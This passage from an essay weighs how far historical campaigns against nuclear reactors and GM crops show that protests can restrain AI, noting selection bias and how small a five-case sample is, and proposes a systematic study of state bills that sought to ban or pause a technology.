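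Substitutes made both lasting restrictions easier to keep. Utilities could burn coal or gas, and European farmers could plant conventional seeds. Many of the companies could also do business elsewhere, so they had less reason to keep fighting the restrictions. Restrictions on AI may not have these advantages. If one American state blocked a model, its developer could sell it in the other 49, but a national or international limit would leave far fewer alternatives and provoke much more opposition.

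### Forgotten successes and how little five cases prove

Harrison looked for cases in which protests might have helped restrain a technology. That is a reasonable way to find out whether this can happen, but not how often it does. The five cases above have a similar problem, because they are all well known and were chosen for their resemblance to AI.

Relying on famous campaigns against technologies can make success look more or less common than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 campaigns succeed. If historians remember 10 of the successes and 10 of the 80 failures, the success rate seems to be 50%. But a successful campaign can stop a technology so early that everyone forgets it. If historians remember only 2 of the successes and 18 of the failures, the success rate seems to be 10%. Readers can't tell which error they are making unless they know what historians left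 out.

One of Harrison's commenters suggested that when protesters stop a technology, people later dismiss it as "obviously doomed", and Harrison agreed. The reactor moratoria are a partial example. Utilities across the country had stopped ordering plants, so it is hard to know how many the moratoria prevented.

The sample would be too small to estimate a success rate precisely even if it were random. Four of the five campaigns are old enough to judge at ten years. Two, against reactors and GM crops, clearly produced a limit that was still in effect in some form at that point. With two successes in four random cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Changing one judgment, such as by counting the gain-of-function review as a version of the pause, would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

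A more useful study would cover every serious proposal to restrict a technology in a given place and period, including those that failed. For example, researchers could list all the bills that American state legislators introduced between 1970 and 2000 to ban or pause a technology, then record which became law and which of those laws were still in force 20 years later. Most of the bills would probably concern technologies much less powerful than AI.
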